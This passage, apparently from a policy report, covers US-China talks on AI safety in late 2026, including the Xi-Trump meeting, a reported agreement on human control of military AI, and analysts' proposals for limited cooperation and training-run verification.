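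On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda as testing methods for advanced models, human control and warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington announced the new limits on rented chips. When Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the official Chinese summary didn't mention AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

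Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Verifying training runs would need far more precise commitments, including a shared definition of a training run and rules for access to sites.

Several analysts recommend a more limited start. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single treaty. Both countries would first need institutions that can assess the same risks and have enough authority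 to maintain an agreement. A chip register would face a further political obstacle, because the records used to verify a safety agreement could also help Washington enforce the export controls that Beijing wants removed.
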